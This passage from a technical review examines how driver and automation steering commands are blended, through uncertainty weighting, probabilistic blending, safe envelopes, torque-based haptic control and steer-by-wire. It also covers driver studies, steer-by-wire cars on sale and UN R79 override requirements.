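Two robot-arm systems from 2026 estimate what the person wants. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use the operator's gaze and joystick movements to assign a probability *b_i* to each of *n* possible target objects. They then compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

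$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \log b_i$$

It is 1 when all the targets are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With six targets, one at 90 percent and the others at 2 percent each, it is 0.27.

The controller plans the arm's movement by minimising a cost. One part of the cost, with weight *Ĥ*, grows with the distance from the position the operator has commanded, and the other, with weight 1 − *Ĥ*, grows with the distance from the likely targets. Without limits on speed or obstacles in the way, the position with the lowest cost would be

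$$p = \hat{H}\,p_H + (1-\hat{H})\sum_i b_i\,g_i$$

where *p_H* is the operator's position and *g_i* are the targets. This is the blending equation with *w* = *Ĥ*, so the person has more control when the system is less sure what they want.

Twenty participants picked objects out of a container. They took 4.40 seconds per object on average, compared with 11.22 and 24.70 seconds with two controllers that set the robot's help by distance. They felt about as much in control as they did with the faster of those two, although the robot had a much larger share of the control.

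The entropy doesn't measure whether the person or the robot is right, though. If an operator looks steadily at the wrong object and moves towards it, the robot still helps them pick it up. In a car, the list of goals would also have to include everything a driver might want to do, such as pulling over. If pulling over were missing, the system could become certain of some other goal and steer towards that.

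*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* adds an estimate of whether the robot can do the task. Let *a* be the confidence in the person's goal, *b* the confidence in the robot's ability and *δ* the disagreement between their movements, from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. With the paper's settings, the human weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,5(ab-0.4)-\delta}}$$

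If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the person has 11 percent of the control when the movements agree and 26 percent when they are opposite. If *b* falls to 0.2, the person has 75 percent even when the movements agree. Under the formula, *w* can't go below about 5 percent.

Twelve people used it to move and stack blocks, including some of a kind the robot hadn't trained on. They succeeded in 92 percent of trials, compared with 83 percent under manual control and 44 percent when the weight didn't depend on the robot's ability. The paper calls the problem in the last case over-helping, because the robot identified what the person wanted but took over a job it couldn't do. People always did the manual trials first, so practice may explain some of the difference between 83 and 92 percent.

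Of these systems, this one comes closest to covering the four cases. Low variance alone can't take all control from the person, because the robot must also have identified the goal, and its share of control falls when the person opposes it. But the formula doesn't estimate whether the person is right. When the robot's uncertainty is high, a careless operator gets most of the control, as a distracted driver does under the steering rule.

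An estimate of the driver's state can also be wrong. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, design a controller that allows for this while helping with speed during lane changes. They assume that the driver switches between two hidden modes, one for easy and one for difficult moments, and that the system sometimes identifies the wrong one. The controller adds its help to the driver's command without reducing the driver's share, and it keeps disturbances to the following traffic within a limit even when the mode is misidentified. They tested it only in simulation.

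### When neither is reliable

A weight divides control between two parties, but it can't express that both are bad. In the minimum-variance formula, the driver's share is one half if both commands have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and also if both have a standard deviation of 10. With independent errors, the blend has a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees in the first case and 7 in the second. A controller therefore needs a separate check on the blend itself, for example

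$$\frac{V_N V_H}{V_N+V_H} > V_{\text{limit}}$$

and something else to do when the check fails. It also needs an estimate of the driver's variance, *V_H*, that changes with the driver's condition.

The most obvious response is to slow down. If the car's curvature is wrong by *e*, it drifts sideways by about ½*ev*²*t*² in time *t* at speed *v*. With an error of 0.002 per metre, the drift after one second is 0.6 metres at 90 km/h and 0.1 metres at 36 km/h. Braking makes every steering error less harmful, whether the driver or the network makes it, and gives a distracted driver time to look up. The controller that Michelmore and colleagues tested in simulation slowed the car when its network was unsure. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the car also made an emergency stop when the driver's reaction time reached 0.75 seconds. However, their controller only steers, so the simulated driver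 presumably did the braking, and a real driver who was asleep wouldn't have braked.

A warning is less disruptive than braking and may be enough if the driver is only distracted. CARPAL gives a warning when it predicts that the driver will do badly but has low confidence in its own plan. It leaves the driver in control because, Huang and colleagues argue, people accept human errors more readily than automated ones. In their examples, the recorded driver passed the roadworks or the pedestrians safely. If the driver doesn't respond to the warning, the system needs a further step.

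A third controller could provide that step. *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (2018) describes a driving network that learns to imitate a slower, more demanding controller, which plans ahead using a model of the car. When the network's uncertainty is too high, the slower controller takes over again. The uncertainty threshold is not set by hand. In a shared car, such a controller could hold the lane or pull over when neither the driver nor the network is reliable. It would need different sensors, such as radar, because fog that obscures the road from the camera and the driver would otherwise obscure it from the third controller too.

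## When does averaging two steering commands produce an unsafe one?

A car can sometimes pass an obstacle in the middle of the lane on either side. Suppose the driver steers 6 degrees left and the network commands 6 degrees right. Either command alone would avoid the obstacle, but blending them with equal weights gives 0 degrees, and the car drives straight into the obstacle.

Most other weights fail too. If the car must steer at least 4 degrees left or right to get past, any weight between 17 and 83 percent on the human's command causes a collision.

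The average of two safe angles is certain to be safe only if the safe angles form one unbroken range. On an empty bend, every angle from 3 to 7 degrees might keep the car in its lane, so the average of 4 and 6 is fine. If an obstacle makes the middle of that range unsafe, averaging one safe angle from each side can produce an unsafe one. Engineers call this situation multimodal because it has several separate good answers.

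Smoothing the weight prevents sudden jumps in the steering, but it makes the weight pass through the dangerous range, which a step rule would skip. When a low-pass filter moves the weight from 0 to 1, the weight stays in that range for 1.6 time constants. That is 0.13 seconds if the time constant is 0.08 seconds. If the time constant is one second, it is 1.6 seconds, or 45 metres at 100 km/h.

Equal weights occur in practice. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), a robot's operator and an obstacle-avoidance program each have half the influence over its velocity. The designers chose this split heuristically.

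### Trautman's theorem

Linear blending takes a weighted average of a person's command and a machine's. Trautman proved in 2015 that if either the person or the machine has several separate options, linear blending is in general not the best way to combine their commands for safety, efficiency and agreement.

"Best" has a precise meaning here. Let *h* be a path the driver may want and *f* a path the automation may take. Each pair of paths gets a probability:

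$$p(h,f)\ \propto\ e^{-(h-f)^2/2\gamma}\;p_H(h)\;p_N(f)$$

The first factor is high when the two paths are close together, and *γ* controls how quickly it falls as they move apart. The second is high for paths the driver probably wants, and the third is high for paths that are safe and efficient given how everyone nearby may move. The best shared command follows *f* from the most probable pair.

If the system takes the driver's command literally and *p_N* is a single bell curve centred on *u_N* with variance *V*, linear blending is optimal. The most probable *f* is then the minimum-variance average with *γ* in place of the driver's variance, which gives *w* = *V*/(*V* + *γ*).

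If the probability distributions over steering commands have several peaks, linear blending averages the human's highest peak with the automation's. It ignores the other peaks, and the most probable pair of commands may be among them. This is true however the designer measures agreement between the human and the automation.

In the obstacle example, say the automation gives a probability of 0.6 to passing at 6 degrees right and 0.4 to passing at 5 degrees left. Each peak has a variance of 1, and *γ* is 4, so the driver's weight is 0.2. The driver steers 6 degrees left. Linear blending averages this with the right-hand peak and steers 3.6 degrees right, which isn't enough to clear the obstacle.

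Trautman's method keeps both peaks and scores each by its probability times its agreement with the driver:

$$\beta_n\, e^{-(u_H-\mu_n)^2/2(\gamma+V)}$$

Here *β_n* is the probability of peak *n* and *μ_n* is its centre. The left-hand peak scores about a million times higher, and blending within it gives 5.2 degrees left. If *γ* were 400, which allows far more disagreement, the right-hand peak would score higher and the car would pass on the right against the driver's wishes. The car would miss the obstacle in both cases.

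Trautman notes that linear blending is still optimal if the two highest peaks are close together, as when both parties prefer the left, so the theorem doesn't imply that every average is dangerous. The method assumes that nearly all of the automation's probability is on safe paths. A network that imitates drivers from camera images has no collision check to ensure this. If it gave some probability to a dangerous path and the driver steered that way, the method could help the driver follow it.

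Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that keeping the average but adding a rule to ignore unsafe commands from the person can backfire. In one thought experiment, a robot's operator hears that a lift is about to arrive and knows that the crowd in front of it will clear. The operator sends the robot straight ahead, but the rule rejects the command because people are still standing there. The robot instead goes round the edge and gets caught among the people boarding the lift.

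The rule does work in another example, where a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly thinks the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. Uncertainty weighting would also help in that case if the network's uncertainty about the road were low.

Trautman's 2015 paper contains no experiments, but *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, by Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues, later tested a practical version of the method. Ten people without disabilities drove a simulated wheelchair through tight corridors and a narrow doorway. They used a joystick, a set of switches around the head, and a sip-puff switch, which a person works by sucking or blowing. The table shows the average number of collisions with the two harder devices.

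| | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-puff switch | 29.0 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Head switches | 8.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Both methods helped a lot, and Ezeh and colleagues describe their performance as similar. With the joystick, neither improved driving significantly. Participants generally preferred linear blending with the head switches, perhaps because it restricted their movement less. A companion study, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), found the probabilistic method safer, particularly for novices.

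The simulator result is consistent with the theorem because the linear blend in that study changed its weights with distance. It gave the planner a larger share as the wheelchair got closer to an obstacle, and almost full control when it was very close. Near obstacles, where an average would have done the most harm, the user's weight was therefore close to 0, outside the dangerous middle range. The probabilistic method's theoretical advantage is that its final command is always one the planner classifies as safe. It still had collisions, which Ezeh and colleagues blame on imperfect modelling of the wheelchair near obstacles. The squares of the planner's map were about as large as the smallest gaps.

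### Does weighting by variance help?

Uncertainty-weighted steering also changes the weight, but based on the network's variance instead of the distance to an obstacle. The next table applies the capped rule *w* = min(1, Var/16) to the same obstacle. The driver always steers 6 degrees left, and the car still needs 4 degrees to get past.

| Network's outputs | Mean | Variance | Human weight | Steering | Result |
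|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 6 degrees right | 6 right | 0.8 | 0.05 | 5.4 right | Passes |
| Spread around 6 degrees right | 6 right | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | Hits |
| Nine at 6 right, one at 6 left | 4.8 right | 13 | 0.81 | 3.9 left | Hits |
| Five at 6 right, five at 6 left | 0 | 36 | 1 | 6 left | Passes |
| All close to 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | Hits |

The rule works when the network's outputs split evenly between left and right. Their mean points at the obstacle, but their variance is so high that the rule gives the mean no weight, and the driver steers around the obstacle. The rule also works when the network has low uncertainty about going right, although this may alarm a driver who meant to pass on the left.

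Moderate uncertainty is worse than either extreme. If the network's mean is 6 degrees right, the car hits the obstacle whenever the standard deviation is between about 1.6 and 3.7 degrees. Tuning *κ* moves this band but can't remove it, because a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 has to pass through the intermediate values that steer the car into the obstacle.

In the last row, the harmful averaging happens inside the network. A network trained on squared error can learn the average of left and right, as at the junction where half the recorded drivers turned each way, and output that average with low variance. The driver then has less than 1 percent of the control over steering and would have to turn the wheel 640 degrees to the left to change the blended command by 4 degrees.

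Real recordings are probably less evenly balanced than this. Once a recorded driver began to swerve, the camera also pointed to one side, which would help the network select a direction. The danger is greatest just before the swerve, when the car can still go either way and the network has to select one.

### Steering ranges in place of a single angle

In their steering-bounds paper, Amini and colleagues avoid this by having the network predict a probability for each of 15 bins of steering angles. The bins run from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right. They are 2.5 degrees wide near the centre, where most driving happens, and up to 40 degrees wide at the extremes. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to the bin the driver used. If half the drivers went left and half went right, the best prediction is 50 percent for each side and almost nothing for straight ahead.

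The system then turns the bins into a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves. It starts with more curves than it should need, ten in one example, and a fitting procedure shrinks the unnecessary ones to nothing. Each remaining curve *k* stands for one possible manoeuvre, with a mean *μ_k* and a standard deviation *σ_k*. The allowed angles are those within *ω* standard deviations of any of the means:

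$$S = \bigcup_k\,[\mu_k-\omega\sigma_k,\ \mu_k+\omega\sigma_k]$$

At an ambiguous junction in the recordings, the system found three ranges: 90 to 45 degrees left (turning left), 0 to 22.5 degrees right (carrying on) and 45 to 90 degrees right (turning right).

The driver steers alone within these ranges. Outside them, the car steers halfway between the driver's angle and the nearest allowed one.

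Suppose the ranges around the obstacle are 4 to 8 degrees on each side. A driver who steers 6 degrees left gets 6 degrees left, whichever side the network assigns the higher probability. A driver who steers 3 degrees left gets 3.5.

The second result is better than 3 but still not enough to miss the obstacle, because the controller covers only half the distance to the allowed range and leaves the rest to the driver. The correction can also switch sides abruptly. If the driver's steering changes from 0.1 degrees left to 0.1 degrees right, the command jumps from about 2 degrees left to about 2 degrees right.

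Uncertainty has a different role here than in the variance rule. When the network is less sure of an angle, the curve gets wider and the driver has more freedom before the controller intervenes. But the ranges come from what people did in the recordings, and the controller doesn't check them for collisions.

The team tested the controller in its converted Prius on a 2-kilometre track with large cracks, plants growing into the road and no lane markings. The driver passed ten evenly spaced locations at about 25 miles per hour. In ten laps, the driver steered as correctly as possible at each location, and in another ten tried something dangerous there, such as leaving the road.

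The controller left the careful driver alone 97 percent of the time and intervened against the erratic one 91 percent of the time. The three unnecessary interventions happened at two of the locations, and four of the nine misses happened in the ten laps at a single location. Amini and colleagues found the largest problems on tight turns, where a car has less room for error but *ω* is the same as everywhere else. With a smaller *ω*, the controller would catch more dangerous steering but also interrupt more good driving.

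The test is valuable because it used a real car with a person at the wheel. But the driver was acting out both roles, and leaving the road is a different kind of mistake from choosing the wrong way round an obstacle. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the controller can keep a car on the road than that it can handle several good options.

### Planning inside a safe envelope

A range of steering angles learned from human driving can include a dangerous one. Engineers can instead calculate a safe envelope, a set of conditions that the car must not leave, from the car's physics and its surroundings. *Safe Driving Envelopes for Path Tracking in Autonomous Vehicles* (Brown, Funke and colleagues, 2016) uses two envelopes, one to keep the car stable and one to keep it clear of obstacles. Its controller, designed for a self-driving car, stays as close to a desired path as the envelopes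 allow. In a car that shares steering with a driver, the driver's command can replace that path.

For the obstacle, this means choosing the safe angle closest to the driver's. Steering of 6 degrees left stays as it is, and 3 degrees left becomes 4, the smallest safe angle on that side. This method uses no blending weight, so the result can't fall into the gap between the two safe ranges.

Schwarting and colleagues, whose version of parallel autonomy follows this principle, simulated a left turn across traffic 50 times, randomizing the other cars' positions and speeds. They deliberately gave the system dangerous commands from a real steering wheel and pedals, and it had no collisions. Unlike a steering blend, the system could also brake to avoid a collision. When an aggressive driver accelerated towards passing traffic, it stopped the car and let the driver merge when a gap appeared.

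The system plans up to nearly 9 seconds ahead without predicting what the driver will do. It gives the driver's current command full weight at the start of the plan and a tenth of that weight after half a second. Uncertainty about another car enlarges the area that the plan has to avoid. In one simulated case, the system let the driver merge in front of a second vehicle only when it ignored this uncertainty.

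In *Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance Using a Model Predictive Control*, Avinash Balachandran, Brown and colleagues (2015) point out that intervening earlier is smoother but interferes more with the driver. For instance, moving a car 2 metres sideways in 2 seconds takes a steady sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. If the system waits until only 1 second is left, the same move takes four times the acceleration.

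Engineers have also extended the envelopes. *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety* (2024), from the Toyota Research Institute, covers states in which a car would spin without active control but the right action can still save it. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) finds the safe space by prediction, so engineers don't have to write the shape of every obstacle into the optimisation. It also suggests that people accept intervention more readily on roads, which are highly structured, than in assistive devices such as those used in rehabilitation.

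Another option is to blend probabilities. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, note that if a person commands "up" and the machine commands "right", no single command is the average. They let each party assign probabilities to the possible actions and mix those. If one party chose left and the other right, an equal mixture would go left or right with equal probability, but never straight on. Their method then looks for the behaviour closest to the person's that meets a safety specification, such as a limit on the probability of a crash. They applied it to wheelchair navigation and drone missions. A car would have to keep to the side it chose, because choosing again at random for every frame would make it weave.

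When a driver's command points straight at the obstacle, an envelope can't determine which side they prefer, because 4 degrees left and 4 degrees right are equally close to that command. In *Follow My Lead*, Weiss and Gerdes make this choice a separate step. Their system plans several manoeuvres in parallel, infers which one the driver wants, and then shares control of the steering, throttle and brakes to carry it out. In their lane-changing and overtaking experiments, drivers could guide the system through a sequence of manoeuvres. Averaging is much safer once the system has inferred the driver's choice, because both commands should then steer toward the same side.

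All these methods depend on knowing where the obstacles are. A safe envelope calculated without the parked car will let the driver hit that car. A camera-to-steering network doesn't produce a map of obstacles, so a car that used such a network would need a separate system to build the envelope.

### Merging plans in words

*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) also chooses a manoeuvre before steering, but makes the choice in language. Nguyen and colleagues argue that because a path contains only positions, averaging two paths can produce one that nobody intended, whereas "pass the open door" and "wait for oncoming traffic" can be combined into a sensible plan.

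The system first turns numbers into descriptions. It labels the automation's planned path as a stop, a turn to one side, driving forward or slowing down, according to its length and direction. It describes the driver's braking as light, moderate, strong or maximum, and the steering as left, right or neutral. It also measures the automation's uncertainty from two spreads, the variation among the candidate paths for one frame and the change in their average from frame to frame:

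$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{\alpha\,\text{Var}_{\text{within}}+\beta\,\text{Var}_{\text{between}}}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The designers set *α* and *β* by experiment. When this number exceeds a threshold, the system prompts the driver for input, but the number doesn't set a steering weight.

A vision-language model, OpenAI's o3, receives the descriptions and three camera images taken half a second apart. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then picks either the driver's plan or the automation's, or writes a new one. Conventional software turns the chosen plan into a path and steers the car along it.

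In one example, the driver steers left around an open car door while traffic approaches. The driver's plan is dangerous, and the automation's is too cautious to make progress. The model combines the two plans and treats crossing the solid yellow line as temporary, with the car merging back once it is safe. In another example, sun glare washes out the camera image, and the model detects the glare and defers to the driver.

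Nguyen and colleagues tested the choices in 40 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, with an artificial driver whose plan was right 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. They compared the system with always following the driver and with using a decision tree, a fixed set of rules that another language model had written.

| Driver's plan is right | Always follow the driver | Decision tree | SAFe-Copilot |
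|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 75 percent correct | 59 percent | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent correct | 59 percent | 93 percent |
| 25 percent | 25 percent correct | 62 percent | 90 percent |

The system never rejected a correct plan from the driver. Its only errors were accepting bad plans, which made up a fifth of the plans it took from the least reliable driver. The figures for that driver are consistent only if the driver was right in 40 percent of cases instead of 25, unless the team counted the cases differently.

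The team also showed the scenarios to 38 people, who had 3.3 years of driving experience on average, and 92 percent of their answers agreed with the system's plan. When asked to decide for themselves, they said they would have proposed the same plan in 76.9 percent of answers and that the system's plan was better than their own in 8.8 percent. They called it acceptable but worse in 6.6 percent, unacceptable in 5.3 percent, and were unsure in 2.4 percent. These answers may favor the system because people saw its plan before they said what they would have done. They also judged from still images and text, without driving a car.

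The team ran 180 scenarios from Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tests, in which the system asked for human input when the automation was uncertain. The collision rate fell from 46.1 percent for the automation alone to 38.9 percent, and route completion rose from 65.5 to 74.2 percent. Despite this improvement, the car still collided in more than a third of the scenarios. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of reasoning in language from the benefit of having any human input.

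None of the tests included a controller that averaged the two paths, so they did not test the central argument against averaging. Nguyen and colleagues leave more extensive trials with human drivers, and checks on the model's plans, to future work. Such trials would have to include the model's response time, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second and the open door may be closer than that.

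## How does the blended command reach the wheels, and what does the driver feel?

In most cars, a shaft and a rack connect the steering wheel to the front wheels, so a computer can't set the front wheels to one angle while the driver holds the steering wheel at another. The examples so far have assumed that it can. If the driver holds the steering wheel at 10 degrees, the car steers 10 degrees. To steer 7 degrees instead, a controller has to turn the steering wheel back to 7, moving the driver's hands with it.

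The shaft also hides the driver's command. There is only one angle to measure, and once a motor is turning the same shaft, that angle reflects both parties. A sensor in the column can measure the driver's torque, but the controller would have to guess which angle the driver was trying to reach. (A few cars have had a gear in the column that adds a motor's rotation to the driver's, which allows some blending of angles.)

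Steer-by-wire removes the shaft. A sensor reads the steering wheel's angle, a computer calculates an angle for the road wheels, and a motor turns them. A second motor gives the steering wheel its resistance. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) describes the computer's part as a transformation of the driver's angle:

$$u = g(x,\ u_H,\ r_N)$$

Here *x* is the state of the car and *r_N* is the automation's own goal. The weighted average is one such function. According to the paper, having drivers steer the whole time is an advantage because it keeps them involved. The paper adds that their authority and responsibility depend on how strongly *u* depends on *u_H*. In the blending equation, that dependence is the human weight *w*.

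### Blending torques instead of angles

In a car with a shaft, the weight can scale the assisting torque:

$$\tau = \tau_H + (1-w)\,\tau_N$$

*τ_H* is the driver's torque on the steering wheel and *τ_N* is the torque the automation would apply at full strength. This is haptic shared control, and the wheel settles where the torques balance. To find that angle, treat each party as a spring that pulls the wheel towards its preferred angle, with stiffness *K_H* for the driver and *K_N* for the automation. If we ignore the tyres' tendency to straighten, the wheel settles at

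$$\theta = \frac{K_H\,u_H + (1-w)K_N\,u_N}{K_H + (1-w)K_N}$$

This is also a weighted average, but the driver's actual share of the steering is *K_H*/(*K_H* + (1 − *w*)*K_N*), so it depends on how firmly they hold the wheel. A driver who holds it as stiffly as the automation does has half of the steering even when *w* is 0.

Suppose the network's command is 4 degrees and the driver wants 10. The table gives the resulting steering angle in degrees for human weights of 0.8 and 0.3.

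| Driver | Angles, *w* = 0.8 | Angles, *w* = 0.3 | Torques, *w* = 0.8 | Torques, *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the wheel as stiffly as the automation | 8.8 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Holds it four times as stiffly | 8.8 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| Lets go | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |

When the controller blends angles, the driver can get 10 degrees only by turning the wheel further, to 11.5 degrees at *w* = 0.8 or 24 degrees at *w* = 0.3. A firmer grip makes no difference. When it blends torques, the driver can push harder instead. If the automation's stiffness is 0.5 newton metres per degree, holding the wheel at 10 degrees takes 0.6 newton metres at *w* = 0.8 and 2.1 at *w* = 0.3.

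Torque blending therefore removes most of the lock-out that a confidently wrong network can cause. In the earlier example, a driver who wanted 5 degrees had to steer to −128, because the network commanded 12 and *w* was 0.05. With torque blending and the same stiffness as above, the driver only has to apply 3.3 newton metres, or about 18 newtons at the rim of a 38-centimetre steering wheel. The drawback is that a driver who holds the wheel at the wrong angle also overrides the network.

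The last row of the table assumes that the steer-by-wire motor returns a released steering wheel to its centre. The controller then averages in 0 degrees as the driver's command, so the car turns too little for the bend. The shortfall is worst when the network's uncertainty is high, because the driver's command then gets the most weight. With torque blending, a released wheel moves towards the network's angle. In a real car the tyres would stop it short of 4 degrees, especially at *w* = 0.8, where the assisting torque is weak.

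### The same movement with a different effect

With angle blending, turning the steering wheel another 10 degrees changes the blended steering angle by 8 degrees if *w* is 0.8 and by 3 degrees if *w* is 0.3. A driver who is used to making large corrections at 0.3 will get about 2.7 times the intended effect when the weight rises to 0.8. The driver may then overcorrect in the other direction, and the car could weave until the driver adapts. This problem is separate from the sudden jumps that a changing weight causes while the driver's hands are still.

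With torque blending, a change in the blending weight makes the steering wheel feel heavier or lighter. But a given steering-wheel angle always produces the same road-wheel angle, so the driver can still tell from the steering wheel where the car is steering.

A variable weight can lead the driver to make what human-factors researchers call a mode error. In a definition quoted by de Winter and colleagues, this is an action that suits one mode of a machine when the machine is in another. They note that such errors are more likely when automation has many modes and when the surroundings can trigger a mode change automatically. A weight that follows the network's variance has a continuous range of modes, and a patch of shadow may be enough to change the weight.

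Drivers of steer-by-wire cars already cope with steering that changes. TechRadar's *Mercedes' new steer-by-wire tech is the next big EV trend* describes how the Tesla Cybertruck quickens its steering response for parking. That change depends on speed, which drivers can see and feel, but they cannot directly sense a network's variance.

### How drivers respond to guidance and conflict

Most of the experiments on drivers tested torque guidance, so they provide less evidence about how people adapt to blended angles. In *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020), 15 men drove a simulator in which their torque and the guidance torque together determined the steering. The team capped the guidance at 5 newton metres, or about 26 newtons at the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel, so that a driver could always overpower it.

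The driver's grip on the wheel may be a useful signal for setting the weight. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a system that estimates grip strength from the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. The team tested two opposite rules in a double lane change, one that weakened the guidance as the grip tightened and one that strengthened it. Drivers had a lower workload and a lower risk of leaving the lane when a tighter grip weakened the guidance than with manual steering or fixed guidance, so a tight grip seems more likely to mean that the driver wants control than that they want help.

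In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people drove a simulator while attentive and while distracted, with no guidance, fixed guidance or guidance that adapted to their forearm muscles. Adaptive guidance again gave the lowest workload and the least risk of leaving the lane, for both attentive and distracted drivers. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel, which made their lane changes somewhat shorter.

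In terms of the spring formula, these drivers reduced *K_H* and so gave the automation a larger share, which helps when the automation is right. With blended angles, a loose grip wouldn't shift any control, and the distracted driver would keep whatever share the variance determined. Torque blending doesn't solve the problem entirely, because at *w* = 1 the assisting torque is zero and a distracted driver has nothing to follow.

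Conflict also arises when the driver has a different plan, such as changing lanes while the automation holds the current one. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) detects this by multiplying each party's torque by the car's sideways velocity. If the car is moving left at 0.5 metres per second while the driver pushes left with 2 newton metres and the assistance pushes right with 1, the products are 1 for the driver and −0.5 for the assistance, taking left as positive. The driver is therefore producing the movement and the assistance is opposing it, so the system can switch to following the new lane. In the paper's tests, this made lane changes smoother and improved lane keeping, without significantly affecting the driver's torque or the steering-wheel angle.

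This measure shows whether the car is actually following the driver or the automation, unlike the cooperation index of Hu and colleagues, which multiplies the two commands. It still can't distinguish an intended lane change from a drift caused by drowsiness.

The most relevant evidence from a real car comes from an emergency test on a track, where 45 people drove a research vehicle that could steer around an obstacle by itself. One group had steer-by-wire that disconnected the driver during the manoeuvre unless they countersteered beyond a threshold. Another group stayed connected and felt the automatic steering through the wheel, and a third drove without automatic steering. The disconnected drivers avoided the obstacle better, but they were less able to stop the car when it swerved because of a false alarm.

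Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, studied the same choice in a simulator with 48 people. They point out that a connected driver can disturb an automatic manoeuvre but can also compensate for the automation's faults. Giving the driver a low weight in an angle blend is close to disconnecting them, so it should similarly limit both their interference when the network is right and their ability to correct it when it is wrong.

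### Feeling in control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing an outcome the sense of agency. Drivers' ratings of it don't follow their share of the steering very closely. In the experiment with the motorcyclist, George and colleagues asked drivers after each trial to rate, from 1 to 10, whether they had felt sufficient control over the vehicle. The team had disabled the pedals to isolate the effect of the steering. The quicker drivers may have felt less in control because they were more aware of having to rescue the car from its own automation.

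The robot-arm study by Genua and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since its operators felt about as much in control when the robot did more of the work. People probably feel in control as long as the machine does what they want, whatever the value of *w*. High ratings of control are therefore weak evidence that a driver could overrule the network in an emergency. A direct test would vary *w* while the driver and the network disagreed, then compare the ratings with how well the driver corrected the car.

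### Showing the driver the current weight

Steering torque is the simplest way to show the driver how uncertain the network is. In a steer-by-wire car, the feedback motor could pull the steering wheel towards the network's command with a strength proportional to 1 − *w*, so the driver would feel a weaker pull as the network's uncertainty increased.

But this torque is also proportional to the difference between the wheel's angle and the network's command. With a stiffness of 0.5 newton metres per degree, a difference of 7 degrees at *w* = 0.8 and one of 2 degrees at *w* = 0.3 both produce 0.7 newton metres. When the wheel's angle matches the command, the torque is zero at any weight. The driver therefore learns the network's share only after the two differ, which may be too late.

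The steering wheel could show the automation's plan before the car acts on it. In *Looking Ahead*, Johns, Mok and colleagues built a prototype that moves the wheel to show the driver the automated system's planned path. In a steer-by-wire blend, the wheel's motor would have to signal the plan while the driver was steering, and the controller might register the motor's movement as the driver's command.

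In *Actions Speak Louder*, Mok, Johns and colleagues used a steering wheel that changes shape to support drivers after a transition of control, because they considered sounds and visual displays helpful but limited. A change of shape suits a handover better than it suits a blending weight that varies from frame to frame.

A visual display could show the weight *w* as a bar, separately from the disagreement. The available evidence concerns a slightly different display, which researchers added to haptic guidance in an obstacle-avoidance experiment. The display apparently helped drivers anticipate how their steering would affect the car's path. They steered less on straight sections and liked the combination better, but they passed the obstacle with slightly smaller safety margins. Drivers may need information about the car's path more than the value of *w*, which by itself doesn't tell them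 how far the car will turn.

Sound is better suited to rare events. A tone that followed the weight continuously would probably annoy drivers, but a chime could sound when the driver's share rises past one half. The chime would need two thresholds, like a step rule with hysteresis, or a noisy variance could trigger it repeatedly. There is still no direct evidence that drivers steer better when they can see or hear the current weight.

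### Cars on sale in 2026

Carmakers already sell shared steering by torque in the form of hands-on lane keeping, as de Winter and colleagues note.

Steer-by-wire is rarer. Only Infiniti and Tesla had put it into series production before Lexus, according to Oliveira's *Presentation of Lexus RZ*. Infiniti's version kept a mechanical backup, according to DRIVEN Car Guide's *NZ's next Lexus RZ goes steer-by-wire*, and Electrek credits Tesla with mass-producing the technology first, in the Cybertruck. Mulach (2026) reports in *You've got to be yoking* that Lexus has begun fitting it to the electric RZ600e F Sport Performance. The Lexus steering wheel turns only about 200 degrees from one end to the other.

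In China, the NIO ET9 has steer-by-wire with a range of 240 degrees, and Internet Info Agency (2026) lists models from IM, Li Auto and XPeng that are due to follow. According to Consumer Reports, the Mercedes EQS with steer-by-wire goes on sale in late 2026.

These cars have the hardware that angle blending needs, but no manufacturer is known to use a network's variance to set the driver's share of the steering.

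### What the rules require

Two regulations govern steering assistance in the many countries that apply them, including those in the European Union but not the United States. One of them, *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), covers steering equipment. It permits steering without a mechanical link and normally requires a continuous relationship between the angle of the steering wheel and that of the road wheels. Systems with automatic or corrective steering are exempt, so the requirement doesn't in itself prohibit blending.

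The requirement on overriding is stricter. Drivers must be able to override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. For lane keeping, lane changes, and corrective and emergency steering, this must take no more than 50 newtons of force, which is a torque of 9.5 newton metres on a 38-centimetre wheel. The carmakers' association OICA supported this limit with a bench test in which all participants agreed that they could easily handle 50 newtons. Such a test doesn't measure how quickly a surprised driver applies the force. In 2025 the UN adopted a supplement that clarifies the provisions for steer-by-wire (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2025).

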